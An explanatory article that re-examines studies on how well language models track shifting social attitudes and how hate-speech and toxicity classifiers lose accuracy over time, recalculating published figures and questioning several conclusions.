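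The models had to predict people's answers to the survey. A typical prompt described adults living in Argentina, gave the question and asked for the probability that a member of this population would choose each answer. Some prompts named only the country, some named the country and the year, and some named neither. Daryani and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and averaged the replies.

When the prompt named only the country, the models placed it an average of 0.153 (Gemini) to 0.238 (Qwen) away from its position in the latest survey. The average country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map, so the models' placements reflected recent values fairly accurately. They were much more accurate for some countries than others, with an average error across the four models of 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand.

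Daryani and colleagues then looked for the survey wave closest to each of these placements. They left out four countries whose values had hardly moved. For the other 36, the closest wave was on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest one:

| | Latest wave is closest | Average lag in years | Average lag in waves (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 56% | 4.5 | 0.67 (0.39–0.94) |
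| **Qwen3.6-Plus** | 58% | 4.7 | 0.69 (0.39–1.03) |
| **GPT-5.5** | 42% | 6.0 | 0.89 (0.61–1.19) |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 36% | 7.0 | 0.97 (0.69–1.25) |
| *A wave picked at random* | *30%* | *about 8* | *1.19* |

The last row, which is not from the study, shows what the same measure would give if the models' answers contained no information about time.

### How much of the lag is real

The survey wave closest to a model's placement of a country can be older than the latest wave but never newer. An error toward the country's past therefore counts as lag, while an equal error in the opposite direction counts as zero lag. Because the two errors don't cancel out, any inaccurate model will seem to lag.

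The figure for random picks comes from counting waves. A country with three waves has an average lag of (0 + 1 + 2) ÷ 3 = 1 wave, and a country with four has (0 + 1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 4 = 1.5. Of the 36 countries, 22 have three waves and 14 have four:

(22 × 1 + 14 × 1.5) ÷ 36 = 1.19

All four models did better than this, but only Gemini and Qwen are clearly below 1.19. The interval for Claude Opus 4.8 includes 1.19 and the interval for GPT-5.5 reaches it, so these two models' closest waves are hard to tell apart from random picks.

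A fairer comparison is with a model that is up to date but imprecise. Suppose a country scored 0.00, 0.10 and 0.20 on one axis in three successive waves, and the model's estimates center on the latest score, 0.20, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.15. If the error has the same spread on the map's other axis, the model would miss the country's latest position by 0.19 on average, which is within the range of the real models' errors.

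| Wave | Country's position | Placements closest to this wave | Chance | Apparent lag in waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 0.00 | Below 0.05 | 16% | 2 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 21% | 1 |
| Latest | 0.20 | Above 0.15 | 63% | 0 |

A model with no real lag would appear to lag by an average of 0.16 × 2 + 0.21 × 1 = 0.53 waves, or about three years if the waves are six years apart. The figures for Gemini and Qwen are only slightly higher, so placement error could account for most of their apparent lag. It leaves more of the lag unexplained for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

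Some of the remainder may come from biases that have little to do with time. Claude, GPT and Gemini all placed countries slightly too far towards the traditional end of the map. Nearly every country has moved away from that end, so the bias looks like lag whatever its cause. Claude also spread countries over only 65% of their real range on that axis. This would pull the most secular countries towards the middle even if Claude's information about them were current.

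Every model was closer on average to the latest survey wave than to the one before, but only by 0.004 (Claude) to 0.040 (Qwen), compared with errors of 0.155 to 0.230. The published lags of 4.5 to 7.0 years are therefore poor estimates of how far behind the models are. They could also be too low, because a model with a lag of zero is only level with a survey from between 2017 and 2023 and could have missed any changes since.

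In the same data, the choice of population matters much more than the year. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers differed from the surveyed positions by 0.49 to 0.62, and naming the country reduced that difference by 0.32 to 0.38. Some of this reduction is expected, since no single answer can fit 40 countries. Even so, a moderation prompt that doesn't specify whose reactions count is probably a bigger problem for a developer than a model that is one survey wave behind.

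### How much of the change models reproduce

Daryani and colleagues also asked the models about each country in each survey year and measured how far the answers moved between the first wave and the last. This test does not depend on finding the closest wave. In the ten countries with a clear direction of change, such as Germany, Brazil and Taiwan, Claude reproduced a median of 45% of the real movement, Gemini 56%, GPT 58% and Qwen 68%.

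In the four countries that had hardly changed, the models' answers instead moved more than the surveys did, by 0.113 to 0.170 compared with a survey median of 0.097. Four countries are too few to prove much, but together the two results suggest that models apply a general trend towards secular and tolerant values to every country, and so understate change in some places and overstate it in others.

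If so, models should be bad at dating a country's changes. Daryani and colleagues tested this by comparing each change in a model's answers from one period to the next with the country's real change over the same years. They then shuffled the model's changes among the periods and compared again. If the model's timing was right, the match should get worse after the shuffle. Gemini's match got worse in every version of the test. Claude's did by a margin that barely excluded chance, and GPT's did only in the 14 countries with four waves. Qwen had reproduced the largest share of the movement, but its match was no better in the original order than after the shuffle.

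A general trend is least useful when opinion reverses. In six of the countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, values moved one way and then back. Testing four models on these six countries gives 24 cases. The models' answers turned sharply at the right wave in seven of them, but only four of those seven shifts were at least half as large as the real one. Recent American figures on same-sex marriage and immigration show the same kind of reversal, so a model that extends the earlier trend will get them wrong.

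### The same question in two different years

An average over ten indicators can hide opposite changes in individual questions. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing one question at a time. It uses 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair covers the same question in the same country, in the oldest and newest years available between 1985 and 2022. The 408 questions come from the World Values Survey and the similar International Social Survey Programme.

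To measure how far opinion moved, they use a normalised Wasserstein distance, which takes the order of the answers into account. For a question with K evenly spaced answers, it is:

W = (|F₁ − F′₁| + … + |F₍K₋₁₎ − F′₍K₋₁₎|) ÷ (K − 1)

Here F₁ is the share of people who chose the first answer, F₂ the share who chose either of the first two, and so on. F′ stands for the same shares in the other year. W is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if everyone moved from one end of the scale to the other. One of the pairs asks people in Bangladesh whether army rule is a good way of governing the country:

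| Answer | 1996 | 2018 | Running total, 1996 | Running total, 2018 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12.1 |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 6.8% | 39.0% | 32.2 |
| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 31.3 |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | | | |

W = (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313) ÷ 3 = 0.252, so opinion moved by an average of a quarter of the scale. "Very bad" was still the most common answer in 2018, so a test that asked models only for the most common answer would have missed the change. The most common answer can also change when opinion barely moves. Between 1987 and 1992, the most common American view of conflict between unemployed people and people with jobs switched from "not very strong" to "strong", although W was only 0.024.

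For a yes-or-no question, W is the change in the share who say yes. Excluding people with no opinion, W is about 0.43 for the rise in American support for same-sex marriage from 1996 to 2022. Few questions show that much change. In a quarter of the ChronoCulture pairs, W was at most 0.03, about what chance differences between samples can produce, and in another 53% it was above 0.03 but below 0.10. Only 390 of the 10,360 pairs reached 0.20, even though Saha and colleagues used the longest interval available for each question.

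Researchers asked six models, including GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, to predict the survey answers for both years. To separate ignorance of a country from ignorance of change, they ranked each model's cases by how close its answer without a date came to the nearer of the two surveys, and kept the closest three-quarters. The models came within 0.10 of both surveys in 54–80% of cases where opinion had been stable, but in only 10–20% of those where it had shifted by a W of 0.20 or more.

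The main reason is that a model's two predictions tend to stay close together. In 80–87% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, both predictions were nearer to the same year's survey. For the largest shifts, 10–33% of the models' prediction pairs were identical. When the predictions differed, the change was usually in the right direction, but its median size was only 26–40% of the real change. As on the map of values, models also predicted change where there was none, with the two predictions differing by more than 0.03 in 30–36% of stable pairs.

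For most questions, a model's answers would be more accurate if they ignored the date. Saha and colleagues used each model's undated answer as its prediction for both survey years. This came within 0.10 of both surveys in 48–68% of pairs with moderate shifts, compared with 44–66% for the dated predictions. The method cannot work when two surveys are more than 0.20 apart, because no single answer is within 0.10 of both. Models have some information about how opinion has changed, but it improves their answers only when the change was large.

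Accuracy on current opinion is a poor guide to accuracy on change. In the World Values Survey pairs, the models got both years right for 71% of stable questions about democracy and political engagement, one of their best topics, but for only 17% of questions on that topic where W was 0.10 or more, their worst result for any topic. In the other survey programme, they got both years right for 40% of the family questions that had shifted that much. When opinion was stable, the models did about equally well in Western countries and in the Middle East and North Africa, but when it had shifted, they got both years right in 35% of Western pairs and 16% of Middle Eastern and North African pairs.

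Saha and colleagues also looked for a default year by comparing each undated answer with every available survey. The newest survey was the best match in only 46–48% of cases, and they conclude that undated answers often resemble earlier attitudes. This conclusion has the same weakness as the lag in years, because an imprecise answer will often land nearest to an old survey by accident. In their own comparison for Llama-3.3-70B, the newer of two surveys was the best match 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random picks. With three or more surveys, the newest was the best match 36.3% of the time, compared with 30.9% for random picks. The model's answers matched the newest survey slightly more often than chance, so the result is not evidence that they default to earlier attitudes.

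### Naming a year in the prompt

If a model mixes attitudes from several decades, the simplest remedy would be to tell it which year to describe. Daryani and colleagues found that naming the year of the latest survey changed every model's average distance from that survey by less than 0.01. This is a weak test because a model given no year already describes something close to the present.

Saha and colleagues tried older years too. They define the benefit of naming a year as the error without it minus the error with it, so a positive number is an improvement. These are the lowest and highest averages among the six models:

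| | Naming the older year | Naming the newer year |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −0.008 to 0.000 | −0.007 to −0.001 |
| Pairs with W of at least 0.20 | +0.030 to +0.046 | −0.005 to +0.003 |

Specifying a year in the prompt worsened about as many answers as it improved. It helped only when the model had to describe a distant past that differed greatly from the present, and even then the gain was small compared with a shift of 0.20 or more.

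An instruction to "judge by the standards of December 2026" is therefore unlikely to bring a moderation model up to date. The date gives the model no information about what people thought at the time, and if it falls after the training cutoff, the model has little or no text to draw on. Adding a recent survey result to the prompt would at least supply that information.

These tests leave room for better methods. Both teams told the models to reply with numbers only, and Saha and colleagues limited each reply to 120 tokens, so the models could not write out their reasoning or search the web. Daryani and colleagues note that the models' weights may contain historical information that a simple instruction fails to bring out.

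### Why another study finds agreement with the present

An earlier study seems to contradict the claim that models lag. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) used 75 questions asked in each of the last three waves of the World Values Survey. They asked models to estimate how humans might respond, without naming a country or year. The answers from both GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were closest to those in the latest wave. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the people who rate models' answers during post-training have contemporary views, and because the internet holds more text from recent years.

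Their choice of countries may have favoured this result. They compared each model only with countries whose latest answers it matched about as well as the worldwide average did. Models match most countries less well than that, so this rule tends to select countries where the fit with the latest wave was unusually good. The fit with earlier waves would then probably look worse even if the model's answers did not generally fit any one period better than the others.

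A liberal slant could produce the same pattern. Most countries have moved towards self-expression values, and Daryani and colleagues found that three of their four models placed countries further in that direction than the surveys did. A model that overstates tolerance everywhere will match the newest survey wave best, even if it contains no information about when attitudes changed.

The studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In the data from Daryani and colleagues, the latest wave also fits best on average, and in ChronoCulture the newest survey is the best match slightly more often than expected by chance. All three results are compatible with models that represent roughly recent opinion imprecisely and represent poorly how that opinion developed.

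### Predicting a survey and judging by it

None of this measures how a model's picture of social attitudes becomes outdated after its training cutoff. The surveys ended in 2023 or earlier, before any of the models tested by Daryani, Saha and their colleagues were released. The models' errors must therefore have other causes, such as training text from many different years or too little text about some countries. Changes in opinion after the cutoff add to these errors, at a rate that depends on how fast opinion moves.

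On a yes-or-no question, an error of 0.10 is ten percentage points. Suppose a model starts out that far off and changing opinion adds another ten points. This would take about six years at the pace of opinion on same-sex marriage from 1996 to 2022, a century at the pace of opinion on abortion before 2005, and about five months at the pace at which opposition to immigration fell after June 2024. For most questions, a model's initial error therefore probably matters more than its age, but on a few contested political questions, the error added by age can exceed the initial error within a year.

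All three studies asked models to predict other people's answers, but a model that knows a norm may not use it in its own judgments. In 2026, 57% of Americans told Gallup that changing one's gender is morally wrong, up from 51% in 2021. Suppose someone posts that opinion under a transgender woman's holiday photo, and a platform asks a model whether the comment is abusive. The poll result doesn't determine the answer, because many people who share the opinion would still call the comment abusive there. Whether a model should follow current opinion is a separate question.

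To test a model's judgment, researchers would need verdicts that people gave on the same messages in different years. They could see which year's verdicts the model's most resemble, then give the model current survey figures and ask it to judge the messages again. If its verdicts still matched those of an earlier year, the problem would be the standard it applies.

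## How safety classifiers age

A safety classifier uses what it has learned about words and norms to make decisions, such as whether to block a message. As it ages, it can make two kinds of error more often. It can miss harm expressed in words it has not learned, for example by treating the insult "gammon" as a reference to ham. It can also keep flagging speech that has become acceptable, such as a slur that the people it once targeted now use among themselves.

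Lowering the score at which the classifier flags a message makes it catch more abuse but also flag more harmless messages. Raising the score does the reverse, so moving the threshold does not fix both errors. To see which error has grown, a researcher needs recall and the false-flag rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags. Unlike F1, which most studies of ageing classifiers report, neither depends on the base rate. The published scores are often enough to calculate both, and the figures marked "reconstructed" in this section come from such calculations, not from the researchers themselves.

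### A falling score on Italian tweets

Contro l'odio ("Against Hate") is an Italian website that began tracking hate speech against immigrants, Muslims and Roma on Twitter in 2018. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) studied whether a classifier for such a site would stay accurate over time. They trained two classifiers on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on roughly 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. One was a support vector machine, an older method that gives each word a weight, and the other was AlBERTo, a language model pretrained on Italian tweets.

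Over those six months, AlBERTo's F1 for hateful tweets fell from 0.557 to 0.330 and the older method's from 0.540 to 0.256. Justen and colleagues describe a drop of this size as crippling for practical use. But the share of tweets that annotators labelled hateful also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%. If π is that share, R is recall and P is precision, then:

false-flag rate = π × R × (1 − P) ÷ (P × (1 − π))

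| AlBERTo | September 2018 | February 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets labelled hateful | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Precision | 0.600 | 0.218 |
| Recall | 0.535 | 0.707 |
| F1 | 0.557 | 0.330 |
| False-flag rate (reconstructed) | 17% | 24% |

Hateful tweets were rarer in February than in September, and this accounts for almost all of the decline in F1. AlBERTo flagged a larger share of both hateful and harmless tweets in February. If its recall and false-flag rate had stayed at their September levels while hateful tweets became as rare as they were in February, its F1 would have been 0.32, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation for the older method gives 0.25, against an actual 0.256.

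The labels, rather than the classifier, may have become less reliable. Florio and colleagues point out that the same annotators labelled every month's tweets, using guidelines with examples from earlier years, and suspect that the newer tweets didn't match those examples well. If the annotators missed some hateful tweets in February, AlBERTo was right about some of the tweets it seemed to flag wrongly.

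Training on more recent tweets improved AlBERTo's overall score. When Florio and colleagues trained it on all the labelled tweets from September to January, its macro F1 for February was 0.679, compared with 0.587 for the version trained on the old tweets. Both versions judged the same tweets, so the base rate was the same. The newer version also flagged fewer tweets. Its reconstructed false-flag rate was 9% instead of 24%, and its recall was 54% instead of 71%. A site that wants to count hateful tweets would probably prefer the newer version, while one that sends every flagged tweet to a human moderator might prefer the old one.

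Florio and colleagues also estimate that training data should be at most six months older than the text it is used on. Their experiment could not establish this limit, because it compared tweets from the previous five months with tweets from 2015 to 2017 and included no tweets from the time between.

### Comparisons that hold the base rate steady

Justen and colleagues provide better evidence that classifiers age, using 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper. They trained one classifier on comments from before November 2019 and a second on the same number of comments from the whole period up to June 2020. They then tested both on other comments from the last eight months of that period. A change in the share of abusive comments would affect both scores, so it could not by itself cause a difference between them.

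| Month of the test comments | F1, older training data | F1, training data from the whole period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

Over all eight months, the scores were 0.590 and 0.632. The gap opened suddenly in March, when the pandemic became a common topic in the comments. "Corona" appeared 123 times in January and February and 3,019 times in March and April. Words like "Maskenpflicht" (mask mandate) were not among the 3,000 terms that the older classifier could use.

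Between November and June, the older classifier's F1 fell by 0.182 and the second classifier's fell by 0.121, so about two-thirds of the older classifier's drop was common to both. Harder comments or a change in the share of abusive comments could have caused this shared drop. Ageing could also have caused it, because only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months. For the same reason, the gap between the two classifiers probably understates how much fully current training data would have helped.

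Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, controlled the base rate directly. They took five collections of posts in four languages and divided each one twice. In the random division, the training and test posts came from the same dates. In the division by date, the classifier trained on the earliest 70% and was tested on the latest 15%. The share of abusive posts was the same throughout. These are the macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for small language models that Jin and colleagues trained on each collection:

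| Collection | Period covered | Random division | Division by date | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 | 16.9 |
| Italian tweets, hatred of immigrants, Muslims and Roma | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 | 9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Chinese Weibo posts, sexism | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 | 0.7 |
| English tweets, general abuse | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 | 0.5 |

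For the collection with the largest loss, the published scores also reveal which error grew. Jin and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall, with the last two averaged over the abusive and harmless classes. Together these fit a collection in which about 32% of the tweets are abusive. If f is the false-flag rate, the scores for the division by date give two equations:

(R + 1 − f) ÷ 2 = 0.652

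0.32 × R + 0.68 × (1 − f) = 0.768

The calculation gives a recall of about 33% and a false-flag rate of about 3% on later tweets, compared with 74% and 9% for the random division. The classifier wrongly flagged fewer harmless tweets in the later set, but it missed about two-thirds of the abusive ones. A moderator who looked only at the flagged tweets would have thought it was working well.

OpenAssistant, a general language model that Jin and colleagues prompted without training it on these tweets, scored 64.3 on the random test set and 71.5 on the later one, where it beat the specially trained classifier. This suggests that the later tweets were not simply harder. New vocabulary could explain the classifier's weaker performance on them, but a change in the type of abuse could also contribute. The collection combines sexist and racist tweets, and if the balance between them changed over the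 33 months, the classifier would have met more of a kind of abuse it had seldom seen.

The Chinese collection covers the longest period but shows almost no loss in performance. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because it concerns only sexism, so its topics changed less. As with other classification tasks tested on dated text, the number of years between training and use is a poor predictor of how much performance drops.

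### Language models on six years of Reddit posts

These classifiers were trained on a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of labelled examples. Large language models are trained on far more text and might handle change better. In their paper on evolving hate speech, Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and two commercial moderation services, on 3,000 posts written between 2017 and 2022 from a Singaporean Reddit collection. They instructed the language models to classify each post as "respectful" or "toxic" and calculated separate F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts in each year.

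Most of the models seemed to get worse at recognising hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.762 in 2017 to 0.603 in 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues attribute the pattern to outdated word associations and conclude that it raises concerns about safety.

A falling base rate would produce the same pattern, and one of the weakest models makes it possible to check. FLAN-T5-small had an F1 of zero for hateful posts in every year, which suggests that it called every post harmless. The recall of such a model on harmless posts is 1, and its precision is simply q, the share of posts that are harmless. Its F1 for harmless posts is therefore 2q ÷ (1 + q), which rearranges to:

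q = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

The model's published scores of 0.6708 for 2017 and 0.8278 for 2022 imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%.

With those shares, GPT-4o's two F1 scores reveal its recall and false-flag rate. Let A be the share of all posts that it correctly called hateful, B the share that it correctly called harmless and E the share that it got wrong:

F1 (hateful) = 2A ÷ (2A + E)

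F1 (harmless) = 2B ÷ (2B + E)

A + B + E = 1

For 2017, the solution is A = 0.400, B = 0.350 and E = 0.250. Recall is 0.400 ÷ 0.495, or 81%, and the false-flag rate is (0.505 − 0.350) ÷ 0.505, or 31%. For 2022, the solution is A = 0.238, B = 0.449 and E = 0.313, so recall is again 81% and the false-flag rate is 36%.

GPT-4o therefore caught the same proportion of hateful posts in both years. Its F1 fell from 0.762 in 2017 to 0.603 in 2022, and about four-fifths of that fall occurred because hateful posts made up a smaller share of the 2022 data. If only that share had changed, and recall and the false-flag rate had stayed at their 2017 values, F1 would have been 0.635. The rest of the fall comes from a higher false-flag rate in 2022. That rise could be due to chance, because the scores are consistent with a 2017 sample of only about 120 posts, roughly 60 of them harmless.

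Here are the reconstructed rates for four of the models:

| Model | F1 for hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | Recall, 2017 → 2022 | False-flag rate, 2017 → 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.76 → 0.60 | 81% → 81% | 31% → 36% |
| mT0-large | 0.50 → 0.38 | 49% → 49% | 44% → 44% |
| Perspective API | 0.49 → 0.44 | 35% → 34% | 8% → 8% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 → 0.56 | 74% → 66% | 23% → 30% |

Neither error rate changed for mT0-large, which Di Bonaventura and colleagues use as their example of long-term decline. Both error rates rose for FLAN-T5-xl, and the other larger FLAN models moved in the same direction. But these changes are small enough to be due to chance, and the models' agreement adds little evidence of a decline because they all judged the same 120 or so posts from 2017.

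Even a real decline would not have measured ageing after a cutoff for most of the models, because nearly all the posts were written before their cutoffs, which are November 2022 for FLAN-T5 and mT0 and October 2023 for GPT-4o. Only GPT-3.5-turbo has a listed cutoff well before the last posts, in September 2021. Its reconstructed recall was 87% in 2017 and 93% in 2022, with a false-flag rate of 66–67% in both years. It flagged far too much, but there is no sign that it missed more hate after its cutoff.

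### Whether undated benchmarks rank models correctly

Developers usually choose between classifiers by testing them on a benchmark of undated posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ran their 20 models on four such benchmarks and compared the rankings with the ranking from the Reddit posts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. All four published correlations are negative, though every interval includes zero. The researchers conclude that undated benchmarks are an unreliable guide.

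The published scores do not support those correlations. For 20 models, where d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (20 × 399)

For HateCheck, one of the undated benchmarks, the squared differences add up to 396, so ρ = 1 − 2,376 ÷ 7,980 = 0.70. The other benchmarks give similar results:

| Benchmark | Published correlation with the Reddit ranking (90% interval) | Reconstructed from the published scores |
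|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.70 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | 0.70 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | 0.75 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.66 |

A simpler check supports this. Eight of the ten best models on HateCheck are also among the ten best on the Reddit posts, when about five would be expected if the rankings were unrelated. The published correlation between HateCheck and Dynabench is also much lower than the scores imply (0.39 instead of 0.93), so the researchers probably made an error in calculating the correlations.

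The model that scores highest on an undated benchmark can still do worse than others on real posts. A RoBERTa model trained on four rounds of deliberately difficult examples ranked first on HateCheck, with a score of 0.95, but only ninth on the Reddit posts. GPT-4o ranked fifth on HateCheck and first on the Reddit posts. Neither ranking measures how well a model's performance holds up over time. The Reddit score is an average over six years, so a model that starts high and declines steeply can beat one that stays level.

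### New words and young users

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested the effect of new words separately, using 341 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair were identical except that one used a new word and the other used an ordinary word or phrase with the same meaning. A reliable classifier should give both the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so for 9.4% and Perspective API for 2.9%. Some models never changed their label, but only because they gave every sentence the same one.

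Few of the sentences in this experiment are hateful. OpenAI's moderation service labelled every sentence harmless and had a macro F1 of 0.484, which is possible only if about 6% of the sentences were hateful, or some 21 of the 341 pairs. GPT-4o changed its label for about 32 pairs, so at least 11 of those were harmless. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a change of wording alters a model's verdict than of how much new hate speech a model misses. It also lacks a comparison in which one ordinary word replaces another, so a model that is sensitive to any substitution would appear to have trouble with neologisms.

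Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, looked at words more likely to matter for safety. They collected 100 expressions that children born since 2010 use on gaming, social media and video platforms. Mehta, who was in middle school at the time, belongs to this generation. Many of the expressions sound harmless. "Let him cook" can encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who is about to fail, and "Is it acoustic?" can be an insult based on the word "autistic".

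They compared 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four models. Each group had to explain what an expression meant, how its meaning varied between platforms and how it could be harmful:

| | Meaning | Variation by context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 11–14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
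| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models did about as well as the adults who are supposed to protect these children. Claude and the moderators differed by four points on possible harm, which could easily be due to chance with 100 expressions. Replacing an outdated classifier with a human moderator would not solve the problem unless the moderator knew how children talk.

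The measured gap between the children and everyone else is probably larger than the real one. Mehta and Giunchiglia marked the models' answers against interpretations that children of the same generation had approved, which favours the children. The groups also did different tasks. The children saw screenshots and imagined conversations, and the moderators judged realistic cases. The models received only the expression, and an expression such as "Let him cook" has no single correct safety rating without the conversation around it.

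Only one of Mehta and Giunchiglia's results directly concerns the age of expressions. Parents correctly interpreted 31% of expressions less than three months old, compared with 68% of all the expressions. They did not publish a similar comparison for the four models, all of which are now out of date, so the study describes one year's slang but doesn't measure how fast a classifier falls behind.

### Reclaimed slurs and other false flags

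Researchers have paid much more attention to missed harm than to false flags on speech that has become acceptable. One reason is that these false flags barely change a classifier's overall score. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 comments on a forum each month contain a certain slur, and a classifier flags all of them. When the classifier was trained, 900 of the 1,000 were abusive. Since then, members of the group the slur targets have begun using it among themselves, and now only 300 are abusive. The classifier makes 600 more false flags a month, but its false-flag rate for the whole forum rises by only about 0.6 percentage points. Nearly all the additional false flags are on comments by the people the rule against the slur was meant to protect.

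More training text does not necessarily fix this. The same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and abusive from a stranger, and a classifier given only the sentence has to treat both alike. To distinguish them, it would need information about the speaker or the conversation, but people may not want a platform to record which groups they belong to.

The closest thing to a historical resource is HALTT, which Franzese and colleagues published in November 2026. It lists 19 words that have both a neutral and a derogatory sense, including "snowflake", "curry" and "scab". The team began with 21,263 entries from nine existing lists of offensive words and checked them against American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and about 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024. They used dictionary definitions and frequency limits to reduce the list to 2,503 words, then used a language model, given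 only the definitions, to reduce it to 522.

Next, Franzese and colleagues asked two Gemini models to judge these words twice, once as a linguist of the early twentieth century and once as a modern one. A word counted as changed if a model judged it offensive in one period but not the other. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of the words they picked out, and runs of different models shared about 5%. The researchers therefore ran each model ten times, kept the 23 words that both models had picked out at least once, and removed four by hand.

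Franzese and colleagues suggest using the list to check whether a filter wrongly blocks recipes with curry and whether it flags the word when used as an insult. They did not test any classifier themselves. The check would be useful for finding blunt errors, but most of the words on the list became derogatory long ago, so a current model could pass and still miss a word that became an insult last month. People also change some of their wording in response to moderation.

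All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since the old newspapers seldom printed slurs and most of the modern posts come from extremist forums. They mention reclaimed slurs as a subject for future work. The list therefore cannot show whether words become derogatory more often than they are reclaimed, or how long either change takes.

Other evidence on false flags concerns particular groups of speakers, not the passage of time. Mehta and Giunchiglia report that false-positive rates were 23% higher for variants common in minority youth communities, but they compared only a small number of expressions. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) reports that the first version of Perspective API's toxicity classifier performed badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while the fifth version treated different groups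 more equally. The fault was there from the start, so ageing did not cause it, but the improvement shows that a developer can correct such errors by retraining. It also shows that the flags people receive may depend heavily on which version a platform uses.

### When the system underneath changes

A classifier can also fail when its developer replaces something it depends on. Some classifiers judge an embedding, a list of numbers that a larger language model produces to represent the text. If the developer updates the larger model, the same comment produces different numbers.

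Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this with 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. They trained a simple classifier on embeddings from small Qwen models, then altered the embeddings of the test comments without changing the classifier. Its ROC-AUC, the chance that it would score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its mistakes, so a team that monitored confidence alone could easily have missed the failure.

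Sahoo and colleagues describe the change that caused this collapse as tiny, about one degree. By their own formula it was much larger. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 numbers, and the embedding as a whole has length 1:

length of the noise ≈ 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

angle ≈ arctan(0.60) ≈ 31°

Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they added one small, identical vector to every embedding. This result is hard to explain, because the addition should have moved all the scores by nearly the same amount and left their order, and therefore the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged. None of the changes they tested came from a real model update, and they say they do not know how large real changes are.

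Their conclusion that developers should retrain a classifier built on a model's embeddings whenever that model changes does not depend on the simulation. Embeddings from two separately trained models may not be aligned, just as word vectors from different decades may not be. A classifier trained on one model's embeddings may therefore fail on the other's, even if the language has barely changed.

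Many users of Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of comments, will soon have to make a change of this kind. In 2017 it was reportedly approving about a fifth of the comments submitted to the *New York Times*, and researchers later adopted it as a standard measure. According to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* by Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, it will remain active until December 31, 2026. Jigsaw will not help users move to another system.

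Switching classifiers could change a platform's moderation more than years of drift. On the 2022 Reddit posts tested by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, Perspective found about 34% of the hateful posts and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o found 81% and flagged 36%. A forum that switched from Perspective to GPT-4o with the same settings would immediately catch more than twice as much hate and flag more than four times as many harmless posts, even if its members' language had not changed.

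*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) warns that Perspective's scores could change without notice, and advises researchers to rescore old text before comparing it with new text. Nobody will be able to do that after Perspective closes in December. A researcher who finds a higher toxicity score in 2026 than in a paper from 2021 won't know whether the writing or the service has changed. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, treat the closure as a lesson about relying on such a service for measurement.

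### The missing test of current classifiers

Many developers now use guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested current guard models on text written before and after their training cutoffs. Results for the small classifiers of 2020 or for GPT-4o cannot be assumed to hold for guard models, which differ from them in size, training data and, often, the rules they apply.

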